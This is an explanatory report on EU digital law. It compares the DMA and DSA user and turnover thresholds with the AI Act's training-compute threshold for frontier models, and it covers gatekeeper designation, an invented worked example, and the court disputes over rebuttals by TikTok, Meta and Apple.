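# EU platform-law size tests as models for deciding which AI developers carry safety duties

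## What do user, turnover and compute thresholds each measure?

Laws on digital technology often put their heaviest duties on a few companies, chosen by numerical thresholds. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, uses turnover, market value and user counts to identify "gatekeepers", the platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, puts online platforms and search engines in a top tier once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Laws on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some add a revenue test. Whether AI law should borrow from the platform laws depends first on what each of these numbers measures.

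Lawmakers use tiers because duties cost money and regulators have limited staff. An annual risk assessment with an outside audit makes sense for a service whose failures could hurt millions of people, but much less sense for a company of ten. To set up a tier, lawmakers choose a trigger and a duty. The trigger is the measurable fact that brings a company in, such as users, revenue or training compute. The duty is what the company must then do. Often a regulator must formally designate the company before the duty applies.

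Lawmakers can change the trigger or the duty alone, though the two are easy to confuse because one label, such as "gatekeeper", covers both. For example, they could use the DMA's trigger for a duty to test AI models for hacking ability. The DMA requires some gatekeepers to offer users a choice of web browser, but that duty would not make an AI model safer. Anyone borrowing from the DMA for safety purposes would therefore mostly want its trigger and the procedure around it.

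Nearly every trigger is a proxy, which means a regulator counts one thing in place of another that matters more but is hard to measure. Proxies cover some companies that don't have the property the lawmaker cares about and miss some that do. Lowering a threshold means missing fewer dangerous models but covering more harmless ones.

A lawmaker can reduce both errors at once only by using a better proxy or reviewing individual cases. The DMA and the EU's AI Act both allow such review. A company over the threshold can argue that its case is an exception (presumption and rebuttal), and the regulator can bring in a company or model below the threshold after an overall assessment (qualitative designation). The DSA has neither mechanism, so for the types of service it covers, designation depends only on the user count.

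### The three laws

The DMA exists to keep digital markets "contestable and fair". Markets are contestable when rivals can overcome barriers to entry and challenge the gatekeeper on the merits of their products. They are fair when the gatekeeper doesn't take a disproportionate advantage from the businesses that rely on it. The law covers only listed "core platform services", such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Its main thresholds are either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

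The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DMA and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement. There were seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them in April 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). The Commission had just finished its first review of the law and decided to keep the designation criteria unchanged, according to its *DMA Review*.

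The DSA's stated aim is a safe, predictable and trusted online environment. Its main concerns are illegal content and the wider harm that disinformation and similar material can do to people and public life. Every intermediary service has some duties, but very large online platforms and very large online search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs) have the most. They must assess the systemic risks their services create, take steps to reduce them, and pay for independent audits. The Commission supervises this top tier and shares the rest of the work with national authorities. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

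The AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission describes its purpose as promoting the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, with bans at one end and no obligations at the other. (When the Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that 85% of systems would fall in the group with no obligations.)

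General-purpose AI models have separate rules, with an upper tier for models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is presumed to be in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

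The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a provider at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The tier for the most advanced AI models therefore has the lowest maximum fine of the three upper tiers as a share of turnover. The Act's highest fines, 7% or €35 million, are for prohibited uses of AI, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

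### Capability, reach and market power

A lawmaker who wants to regulate "the big AI companies" could have any of three things in mind. The first is dangerous capability, meaning the harmful things a model can do or help somebody do, such as automated hacking. The second is reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model or service, which affects how much damage a fault would do. The third is market power, which here mostly means the ability to dictate terms to businesses and users who have no alternative.

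Wide reach, dangerous capabilities and market power tend to occur together in today's largest companies, which is probably why people treat them as interchangeable. But a company can have one without the others. A laboratory with a few hundred outside testers could have a model with dangerous capabilities and almost no reach. A homework helper running on an old model could have 50 million users and no capability that would worry a security expert. A company that rents out scarce computing power could have a great deal of market power over AI developers without training an advanced model of its own.

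Training compute is a proxy for capability, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk if someone misuses the model or it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Each of these links is weaker than the one before, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

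Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, roughly a thousand of them would need a year to reach 10^25 operations.

User counts measure reach almost directly, but a model has no users while its developer is still training it, and by then it may already be worth stealing. For this reason, Heim and Koessler rule out user numbers as a first filter before release, though they suggest combining them with compute later to identify the most widely used models.

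The same user number can also measure different things. Both platform laws use 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population. In the DSA, the figure is a proxy for the scale of possible harm to the public. The DMA uses it only together with a minimum of 10,000 business users, because that law is meant to address businesses' dependence on the platform to reach those people. A popular service that no business sells through could therefore have 45 million users and still fall outside the DMA's threshold.

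Turnover and market value are the most indirect indicators. The European Union's legislators reasoned in the DMA's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) that high turnover combined with many users reflects an ability to make money from those users, which in turn reflects a gateway position. Market value indicates the ability to make money from users in the near future. Both also indicate financial strength, including the means to buy other companies.

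| Threshold | Headline figure | What it stands for | Target it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU turnover or market value (DMA) | €7.5 billion or €75 billion | Significant impact on the EU market | Market power |
| End users and business users (DMA) | 45 million monthly and 10,000 yearly | Businesses' dependence on a gateway | Market power |
| Active recipients (DSA) | 45 million monthly | Scale of possible effects on society | Reach |
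| Training compute (AI Act) | 10^25 FLOP | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models | Dangerous capability |

The AI Act's row slightly simplifies the law. "Systemic risk" in the Act covers both a model's reach in the EU market and its possible harm to safety or fundamental rights, so the compute threshold is a partial proxy for both. Heim and Koessler think this is reasonable up to a point, since people can be expected to use more capable models more widely. But compute doesn't indicate market reach when a developer does not release a very capable model.

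### Do the platform laws target market power directly?

The common claim that platform laws target market power directly, while compute thresholds measure a technical input, is about half right for the DMA.

To show abuse of a dominant position under EU competition law, an authority must first define a market by working out which products customers treat as substitutes, then establish that the company is dominant in that market and abused its position. The DMA requires none of this. EU legislators wrote in its recitals that competition law acts after the conduct has occurred, through long investigations of complicated facts, and doesn't deal effectively with gatekeepers who are "not necessarily dominant in competition-law terms". When a company over the thresholds argues that it is an exception, the Commission is to discard any economic argument about how to define the market.

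The DMA uses size as a proxy for gatekeeping, and the proxy can fail. For instance, the turnover figure covers the whole corporate group, which could earn most of its money in a business that has little to do with the platform. In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023) similarly interpret the law as a response to platform size and gatekeeping rather than to the monopoly power that antitrust law addresses.

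Market power in a loose sense is still the reason for the DMA, even though the Commission ordinarily checks size. The law's recitals refer to "considerable economic power" and to imbalances in bargaining power, and a hold over businesses that can't reach their customers any other way is close to what many economists would mean by market power.

The claim is mostly wrong for the DSA. The largest services must assess four groups of risks: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, civic debate and public security; and public health, minors and personal well-being. Competition comes up in passing, as something a person could hamper by misusing a platform's complaint system. The recitals mention turnover and market value, but as signs that a service may be about to grow quickly, in which case regulators can ask for user counts more often.

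The two laws treat Wikipedia differently. The Commission designated it as a VLOP under the DSA in 2023, although a non-profit foundation runs it and it carries no advertising. Under the DMA's recitals, non-commercial collaborative projects shouldn't count as core platform services.

### Two worries about size

Much of the interest in competition-style tests for AI comes from a worry that safety rules will entrench the largest AI companies. The argument is that many safety duties cost about the same whatever the developer's size, because evaluating a model thoroughly takes similar work however much the model earns. Suppose compliance costs €20 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in €10 billion and 20% for one that takes in €100 million. The smaller company may give up or sell itself to the larger one. If that happens often enough, a law meant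 to make AI safer leaves fewer companies in control of the technology, which many people regard as a danger in itself.

Yasar and colleagues already described generative AI in 2023 as an industry driven by a small number of companies, and expected those companies' advantages to become entrenched without intervention. They attributed this to data, integrated products, early starts and the cost of computing power. Their paper therefore supports the premise that the field is concentrated, but doesn't show that safety rules make it more so.

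EU legislators have accepted the general point about compliance costs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that their July 2026 amendments to the AI Act made its measures to support innovation focus on "small mid-cap" companies as well as smaller ones. The 10^25 presumption takes no account of a company's size. But compute costs money, and Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute thresholds is that they tend to spare developers with few resources.

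Exempting small companies would help with entrenchment, where duties fall on developers whose risks don't justify the cost. But an exemption based on revenue or users would also leave out a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model and hasn't sold anything yet. Whether it is worse to cover too many developers or too few depends on how much harm a small developer's model could do, and on how many small developers can build such a model.

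That number is likely to grow. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. But better algorithms and cheaper computing also let less wealthy developers cross any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

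## How does the DMA decide that a company is a gatekeeper?

A company is a gatekeeper under Article 3 of the DMA if it meets three criteria. Each could be disputed at length, so EU legislators attached a numerical threshold to each. In exceptional cases, a company that meets the thresholds can argue that it is not a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate a company that does not meet them on qualitative grounds.

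### Criteria and thresholds

The European Union's legal text pairs the criteria and thresholds as follows:

- The company must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission presumes this if the company had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. In either case, the company must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states.
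- It must provide a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users. The presumption applies if the service had at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year.
- It must have an entrenched and durable position, or foreseeably be about to have one. The presumption applies if the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

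The DMA's turnover and market value tests apply to the whole corporate group, while its user test applies to each service separately. A designation decision therefore names the company and lists which of its services are important gateways. The DMA's main duties apply only to those services, so a group with six core platform services might have duties for just one.

The turnover test looks back three years, but the market-value test looks back only one. The market-value test can therefore cover a company that earns little now but that investors expect to earn a great deal. For an unlisted company, the Commission uses an equivalent fair market value. Because share prices fluctuate, EU legislators wrote in the recitals that some cases may need a closer look, for example if a company's value was far below the threshold in earlier years and was much more volatile than the stock market as a whole.

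The presumption of an entrenched position depends only on how long a service has stayed above the user threshold. A service could keep 45 million users for three years because they have nowhere else to go, or because it competes successfully against strong rivals every month, and it would meet the threshold in either case.

### Counting users

The DMA's Annex defines "active" users separately for each type of service. The table below simplifies six of these definitions.

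| Core platform service | Monthly end users | Yearly business users |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace or app store | People who log in, search, click, scroll or buy | Businesses with at least one item listed or one sale |
| Search engine | People who make a query | Businesses with a website in the index |
| Operating system | People who use a device that runs it | Developers who offer at least one application for it |
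| Virtual assistant | People who activate it, ask it a question or otherwise engage with it | Developers who offer at least one application for it, or make an existing one accessible through it |
| Cloud computing | Customers who use it in return for some form of payment | Businesses that provide cloud services hosted on it |
| Advertising space on a company's own service | People who see an advertisement | Advertisers with at least one advertisement shown |

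Under these definitions, some services can reach 10,000 business users much more easily than others. A search engine gains a business user whenever it indexes a shop's website, even if the owner has never heard of the search engine, while a virtual assistant gains one only when a developer builds something for it. Businesses whose staff only ask the assistant questions don't count, however much they depend on the answers.

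For cloud computing, the end-user threshold is probably the harder one to meet. A provider that sells mainly to companies could be the largest in Europe without ever having 45 million paying customers in a month.

Companies count their own users. Each person counts once per month and each business once per year, however often they use the service. Where people log in, the company must submit figures from those accounts. If people can also use the service without logging in, it must add an estimate based on other data, such as internet addresses or cookies. Under the Annex, companies may submit the best available approximation, but they don't gain a legal basis for tracking anyone. If the Commission doubts a figure, the company must supply data based on a different metric.

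The monthly figure is an average over the "largest part" of the financial year, so that companies can exclude outliers. An unforeseen peak or drop in a single month may count as an outlier, but the effect of an annual sales promotion doesn't.

### A worked example

Haberdale is an invented company that runs an online marketplace for furniture in five member states. Its financial year ends in December.

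| Financial year | EU turnover | Average market value | Monthly end users | Yearly business users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | €3.1 billion | €40 billion | 38 million | 14,000 |
| 2028 | €4.6 billion | €82 billion | 47 million | 19,000 |
| 2029 | €6.0 billion | €95 billion | 55 million | 26,000 |
| 2030 | €7.8 billion | €110 billion | 61 million | 31,000 |

In 2027 Haberdale meets only the threshold for business users. In 2028 it exceeds both user thresholds, and its market value, though not its turnover, is high enough for the Commission to presume a significant impact on the internal market.

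By the end of 2029 Haberdale is worth €95 billion, and roughly one in eight people in the EU use it every month. The presumption doesn't apply yet, because the company has been above the user thresholds for only two years. It applies from the end of 2030. If Haberdale had to qualify on turnover instead of market value, the presumption would apply from the end of 2032 at the earliest, after three consecutive years above €7.5 billion.

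The rule on outlier months could delay the presumption for Haberdale by a year. Suppose its 2028 average of 47 million users came from eleven months at 44 million and one at 80 million. If the peak followed a television programme that nobody expected to be a hit, Haberdale could leave that month out and report 44 million, which is below the threshold. If the peak was the annual Christmas sale, Haberdale would have to count that month.

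### Notification and rebuttal

A company over all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, so Haberdale must notify it by the end of February 2031. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company, which takes the process to about the middle of May. If the company neither notifies the Commission nor answers its request for information in time, the Commission can still designate it using the information available.

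Haberdale can attach a rebuttal to its notification. Under Article 3(5), it has to show that it "exceptionally" doesn't meet the three criteria, despite meeting the numerical thresholds, because of the circumstances in which its service operates. The Commission first checks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If they don't, it can reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do, it can open a market investigation, in which it should try to issue preliminary findings within three months and finish within five. It can also accept the arguments without an investigation, as it had done with seven of the 15 rebuttals it had received by April 2026.

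Recital 23 limits what the company can argue. The burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission should consider only points that relate directly to the numerical criteria. They include:

- the company's absolute size and the number of member states it operates in
- how far its user numbers exceed the thresholds
- how important its service is, given the overall scale of activity in services of that type
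- how many years it has met the thresholds

Haberdale could point out that it has only just completed its third year. It would find it harder to argue that it is a marginal case, because it has 36% more end users than the threshold requires and three times as many business users.

The recital excludes claims about efficiency as well as arguments about market definition. Haberdale might say, for instance, that making sellers use its delivery vans cuts the cost of moving a sofa. The saving could be real, but legislators considered it irrelevant to whether the company is a gatekeeper.

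Hanspach and Kuyterink (2022), in *You Can Try to Keep the Economists Out of the DMA*, write that an important reason for designing the law to keep out economic arguments seems to have been to save the time, money and staff that economic analysis requires. They note that in ordinary competition cases, companies sometimes exhaust the enforcers by persistently disputing theories of harm and claiming efficiencies. But because the DMA's procedure is quick, the Commission may designate a company whose position a full economic analysis would have shown to be weak.

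In practice, the limits are slightly looser than the recital suggests. Article 3(5) refers to the "circumstances" in which a service operates, and the Commission has accepted arguments about how a service works, including the argument that Gmail relies on open email standards.

### Designation below the thresholds

The Commission wouldn't have to wait until 2031 to designate Haberdale as a gatekeeper. Under Article 3(8), it must designate a company that meets all three criteria, even if the company misses one or more of the thresholds. It used this provision in 2024 for Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS.

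This route requires a market investigation under Article 17. The Commission should try to finish it within 12 months and give the company preliminary findings after six. Size and user numbers still count, but the Commission can also consider:

- network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it
- advantages from access to data
- economies of scale
- the cost and trouble of switching to another service
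- the company's ability to use its strength in one business to support another

The Commission must also take foreseeable developments into account, including planned mergers. The recitals mention high growth rates as one sign that a company will become entrenched. If a company is small or medium-sized, the Commission should consider carefully whether the company could do much damage to competition.

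Economists would use many of these factors to assess market power, so this part of the DMA comes closer to measuring it than the thresholds do. The rules on evidence are also lopsided. The Commission can cite the difficulty of switching to designate a company below the thresholds, but going by recital 23, a company above them probably couldn't avoid designation by showing that its users switch easily.

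Qualitative designation may not save much time. Suppose the Commission opens an investigation into Haberdale in January 2030, once it has the figures for 2029, and takes the full 12 months. It would designate the company in January 2031, about four months earlier than under the ordinary procedure. Starting in January 2029 would save about 16 months, but the Commission would then have to base its case on a single year above the user thresholds.

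The law includes a lighter regime for companies that aren't entrenched yet but foreseeably will be. Legislators wanted the Commission to be able to step in before a market "tips", which happens when one service gets so far ahead of its rivals that users and businesses all move to it and competition can't recover.

The Commission can then apply one or more of nine listed obligations, and only those needed to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means. Most of them help users and businesses switch services or use several at once. For example, the Commission could require Haberdale to let sellers offer lower prices on their own websites, or to let users take their data elsewhere. The ban on combining people's personal data across services without their consent isn't on the list.

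The Commission had not used this regime by April 2026. One likely reason is that it requires the Commission to forecast that a market will tip, and good evidence for that may not exist until tipping has begun.

### Splitting services, compliance and review

Since the user thresholds apply to each service separately, a company could try to stay below them by splitting a service up. Article 13 prohibits dividing a service by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around the thresholds, and the Commission can designate the company anyway. Haberdale couldn't turn its 61 million users into two groups of about 30 million by running separate websites for northern and southern Europe, because the Annex rules out treating services of the same type as distinct mainly on the basis of their web addresses or geography.

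However, the Annex also requires companies to count services of the same type separately if people use them for different purposes. If Haberdale opened a marketplace for hiring builders, the two sets of users might well belong in separate counts. Somebody has to decide whether the split reflects how people use the services or only the count the company wants, and the text leaves plenty of room for dispute about that.

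A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply with the main obligations for each listed service and report to the Commission on what it has done. Haberdale's deadline would fall in mid-November 2031, nearly three years after the end of its first year above the user thresholds. Some respondents to the Commission's 2026 review complained about this kind of delay and wanted a look-back period shorter than three years, because services such as AI platforms change so quickly. Others objected that EU-wide thresholds miss companies that control access to customers in one region or a niche sector. The Commission replied that the thresholds "are set correctly" and that qualitative designation can deal with the gaps.

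A company doesn't automatically stop being a gatekeeper when its numbers fall. If Haberdale had only 40 million users in 2032, its obligations would continue until the Commission amended or repealed the decision. The company can ask for this at any time if the facts have changed substantially, but according to the recitals, the change must be enough to alter the Commission's assessment. Even without a request, the Commission must review every gatekeeper at least once every three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, five of the six companies it designated in the first round in September 2023, were due for review in 2026. The Commission must also check at least once a year whether any new companies meet the criteria.

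### Where the thresholds came from

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020), which accompanied the DMA proposal, explains the choice of indicators much better than the choice of threshold values. Staff wanted to measure a platform's size, businesses' dependence on it and how long its position had lasted. They also considered measuring how many users rely on several competing services at once, or how often innovative rivals enter the market, but rejected both in their search for objective numerical criteria.

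They also rejected the test of "significant market power" from EU telecoms law. They thought that analysing markets one by one would fit badly with the variety of platform business models and would miss the power that gatekeepers gain by spreading into many different businesses.

To choose values, staff estimated how many companies various combinations would cover:

| EU turnover | Other conditions | Companies covered |
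|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | One service with many dependent users | More than 25 |
| €6.5–7.5 billion | One service with 30–45 million end users and 10,000 business users | 10 to 15 |
| €5–6 billion | At least two core platform services, one of them with 30–45 million end users and 10,000 business users | 5 to 7 |

Staff concluded that the €1 billion version would produce many false positives. Small changes to the other two made little difference to the number of companies. Requiring a second service mattered more than the exact turnover figure, since it roughly halved the list even with a lower turnover threshold. Staff called choosing between higher and lower thresholds "a legitimate political choice".

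The user thresholds have a loose rationale. Legislators wanted the end-user threshold to represent a substantial share of the EU's population, and the business-user threshold a substantial share of the businesses that use such platforms. For market value, the recitals refer to the average value of the largest listed companies in the EU. Neither the recitals nor the impact assessment explains why the turnover threshold should be exactly €7.5 billion. The final turnover and market-value thresholds look like a compromise. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, notes that they are higher than in the Commission's proposal and lower than in the European Parliament's draft.

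Critics have called the thresholds arbitrary. In the 2026 review, some gatekeepers and trade associations suggested that legislators may have designed the thresholds to target companies from certain parts of the world. The impact assessment gives the critics some support, because staff judged possible thresholds partly by how many companies, and which ones, each would cover. When nobody can measure gatekeeping directly, it is reasonable to check whether a threshold picks out the companies that prompted the law, but this gives less assurance that the threshold suits companies nobody had in mind in 2020.

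The staff also forecast too many gatekeepers. They expected a version of the law similar to the final one to cover 10 to 15 companies, but there were only seven gatekeepers in April 2026. The gap may be partly because the estimate relied mostly on public data and because the Commission has since accepted some rebuttals.

The Commission can update the counting methods in the Annex unless Parliament or the EU's member governments object, but changing the thresholds would take new legislation.

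## What did disputes over gatekeeper designation reveal?

The Commission had received 15 rebuttals by April 2026. Going by its published decisions, it accepted 12 of them, seven straight away and five after a market investigation. It rejected the other three, which concerned TikTok, Messenger and Facebook Marketplace, and the platforms' owners challenged all three rejections in court.

Twelve of the 15 rebuttals succeeded, although the argument should work only "exceptionally". Companies chose which services to contest, and Alphabet didn't try to argue that Google Search was unimportant, so a fairer measure includes the uncontested services. About 35 services had met the thresholds by then: 22 of the 23 on the current list, Marketplace, and the 12 with successful rebuttals. The Commission therefore decided that roughly a third of the services that met the thresholds weren't important gateways.

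No equivalent figure exists for services that the thresholds miss. The Commission has designated only one service below them, iPadOS, but it must find such cases itself, whereas companies above the thresholds must notify it.

The table shows how the disputed cases turned out. Times run from the company's notification or, for iPadOS, from the start of the investigation.

| Service | Route | Outcome | Time to decision |
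|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Presumed, rebuttal rejected | Designated September 2023 | 9 weeks |
| Messenger | Presumed, rebuttal rejected | Designated September 2023 | 9 weeks |
| Facebook Marketplace | Presumed, rebuttal rejected | Designated September 2023, withdrawn April 2025 | 9 weeks |
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Rebutted without an investigation | Not designated, September 2023 | 9 weeks |
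| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Rebutted without an investigation | Not designated, May 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Rebutted without an investigation | Not designated, February 2026 | 10 weeks |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Rebutted after an investigation | Not designated, February 2024 | 7 months |
| X | Rebutted after an investigation | Not designated, October 2024 | 7½ months |
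| iPadOS | Qualitative, below the thresholds | Designated April 2024 | 8 months |

### TikTok's case

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, met the test for a significant impact on the EU market through its market value, not its EU turnover. It told the Commission that most of this value came from its business in China, and that its low EU turnover was a more accurate measure of its impact. The EU General Court disagreed in *Bytedance v European Commission* (2024). It held that a high global value, together with a large number of EU users, reflected ByteDance's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users.

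This follows the reasoning in the DMA's recitals, but it also shows that a company's market value is only loosely tied to its business in Europe. If ByteDance's Chinese business had collapsed for reasons unrelated to TikTok, the company's value could have dropped below €75 billion without TikTok losing any European users.

ByteDance also argued that it had no ecosystem, meaning a set of connected services that makes it harder for people to leave. It added that many TikTok users also used rival apps, a practice known as multi-homing.

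The judges didn't rule out such arguments in principle. They treated recital 23's list of relevant points as open-ended, as long as an argument directly concerns one of the presumptions. But TikTok had grown very quickly without an ecosystem, and young people in particular spent more time on it than on other social networks. A regulator can learn little about dependence from multi-homing if people divide their time unevenly. If a teenager spends an hour a day on TikTok and five minutes on Facebook, a business that wants to reach that teenager can't easily replace a TikTok advertisement with one on Facebook.

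ByteDance's remaining argument was that TikTok was a challenger to the established companies, so its position couldn't be entrenched. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*, the judges accepted that TikTok was a challenger in 2018, but found that it had rapidly consolidated its position and then strengthened it, even after Meta and Alphabet launched Reels and Shorts to compete with it. TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook or Instagram by number of EU users.

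The General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application for an interim order*. It dismissed the case that July, eight months after ByteDance filed it. ByteDance appealed in September 2024 to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case in May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) notes that this was the first dispute over a DMA designation to get that far.

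At the hearing, ByteDance objected that a law meant for entrenched companies also covered fast-growing challengers. Courthouse News reports that the Commission replied that TikTok's explosive growth was the very reason to apply the law, which should stop platforms from becoming untouchable.

The Commission's reply is reasonable as policy, but it better supports using the DMA's unused, lighter regime for companies that aren't entrenched yet. The Commission designated TikTok under the ordinary rules, which treat three years above the user thresholds the same whether the service grew or stayed the same size during that time.

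### How much does a company have to prove?

The main legal question in the appeal is how strong a rebuttal must be before the Commission has to investigate it. The General Court required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. ByteDance thinks this is too strict and told the judges that it only had to call its status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

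On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi sided with the Commission and advised the Court of Justice to dismiss ByteDance's appeal. Schrepel (2026) analyses his opinion point by point in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi would keep the General Court's standard, which he describes as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which had yet to rule when Schrepel wrote a few days later. It leaves out three parts of ByteDance's case because the Court asked for advice only on selected points.

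Under a protection Biondi added for companies, the Commission can't reject a rebuttal that meets the standard without first opening a market investigation. The General Court had said in June 2026, in Meta's case, that the Commission has discretion over whether to open one. The two positions are compatible if the Commission can choose only between investigating a rebuttal that meets the standard and accepting it outright, which it has done seven times.

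Schrepel himself objects that the DMA reverses competition law on nearly every point of evidence. In an abuse-of-dominance case, the authority must prove the infringement. Very large market shares can be evidence of dominance, but the company can rebut that evidence under the ordinary rules and present new evidence to the General Court. Under the DMA, the company bears the burden of proof, must meet a high standard, and must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. Schrepel accepts that legislators designed the law this way and that the reversal is not Biondi's mistake.

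The deadline limited the evidence Meta could use in court. The General Court refused to consider evidence that people must consent before a business can message them on Messenger, because Meta hadn't given it to the Commission first. The court also held that the Commission couldn't have ignored Meta's survey of social network users, because Meta carried it out after the Commission's decision.

A company therefore needs its full case ready within two months of crossing the thresholds. That seems manageable for the companies involved so far, which could tell years ahead that they would qualify. Meta had at least six meetings with the Commission before it notified its services in July 2023. The deadline would be harder on a company that grew quickly to 45 million users, though the DMA's three-year rule gives it plenty of warning too.

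### Why most rebuttals succeeded

The successful rebuttals mostly depended on a service being small relative to its competitors. Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising all met the user thresholds, but they were small compared with Google's search engine, browser and advertising services. A browser that comes with Windows can have 45 million users without being most people's main browser. After a five-month investigation, the Commission concluded in February 2024 that none of the three was an important gateway.

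The Commission also decided that iMessage, Apple's messaging service, wasn't an important gateway for businesses, which made little use of it to reach customers. X's social network, formerly Twitter, also met the thresholds, but the Commission reached the same conclusion after another five-month investigation.

The most recent cases were quicker. Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had met the thresholds, and argued that neither should be designated. In February 2026 the Commission agreed without opening an investigation. It found that relatively few people in the EU used Apple Maps, and that Apple Ads had very limited scale in online advertising.

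Recital 23 allows this reasoning but rules out arguments about market definition. Even so, a share of all activity in a category works much like a market share, with the DMA's list of services used in place of a defined market. The thresholds measure only a service's size. In the rebuttals, the Commission has also considered its size relative to rivals, which is closer to assessing market power.

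How large a company looks depends on which rivals it is compared with. *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the TikTok hearing, describes the problem well in its title.

The EU General Court's *Meta Platforms v European Commission* (2026) recounts that Meta compared Messenger with all communications between businesses and consumers in Europe, most of which took place by telephone and email. Meta argued that Messenger carried no more than 5% of them. In 2020, businesses and consumers had 67 million conversations a day by email and at most 5 million on Messenger. Meta added that 73% of people used more than one messaging service.

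The Commission rejected all of this without an investigation, and the judges agreed. Meta had calculated the 5% with a method from competition law but hadn't explained why that method was relevant. The 73% covered only Germany in 2021, and Meta had no figures on how much time people spent on each service. Email was a poor comparison because people can write to each other across providers, while a business on Messenger can reach only other people on Messenger. Email's openness had also helped Gmail avoid designation. Messenger was far above the threshold for business users, and a survey by European telecoms regulators had found it was the second most widely used communication app, after WhatsApp, in the countries covered.

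Meta complained that the Commission had accepted similar arguments for iMessage, Gmail, Outlook and Samsung's browser. The judges answered that Meta hadn't shown these services were in a comparable position, and that user numbers alone weren't enough to show it.

Meta's complaint has some merit. Bing was also second in its category, yet it didn't count as a gateway. Bing was very far behind Google, so the two outcomes may well be consistent, but outsiders can't easily check. In the published judgment on Messenger, the number of business users is blacked out except for the word "million", and several percentages appear only as wide ranges.

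### What counts as one service?

Meta and Apple both disagreed with the Commission about where one service ends and another begins. Meta notified Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Marketplace, its advertising business and two smaller features as a single social network. Apple, by contrast, notified its app stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions as five separate services, of which only the iPhone store met the thresholds.

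The companies' duties depended on how their services were classified. The DMA requires messaging services on the gatekeeper list to work with rival services, a duty that wouldn't apply to Messenger if it were classified as Facebook's chat function. Counting the app stores separately would have kept four of them off the list.

Both companies lost. In June 2026 the judges held that Messenger was a separate service. On phones, most people opened it through its own app, and they could use it with a deactivated Facebook account. Meta also promoted tools to help businesses find and serve customers on Messenger, and listed Messenger separately in its financial reports. The judges also relied on a rule in the DMA's Annex that a company must count two services separately if they belong to different categories on the DMA's list, however closely it has integrated them.

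Meta pointed out that between 80% and 100% of Messenger's monthly users also used Facebook's other features. It said the Commission should count only the people who used Messenger separately, because otherwise it would count the same users twice. But under the Annex, anyone who takes part in at least one conversation on a messaging service during the month is an active user, and one person can be an active user of several services. If 60 million people used both Facebook and Messenger, all 60 million would count as users of each service.

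Meta also warned that companies would stop developing standalone features if each one could be regulated as a separate service. The judges replied that innovation isn't among the criteria for designation, which is legally correct but doesn't address Meta's concern.

In July 2026, the EU General Court held in *Apple v European Commission* that Apple's five app stores were one service because people and developers used them all for the same purpose, buying and selling apps. Apple had submitted evidence on how often people used each store, what kinds of app they downloaded and how large each catalogue was. The judges saw these as differences between devices, not between purposes.

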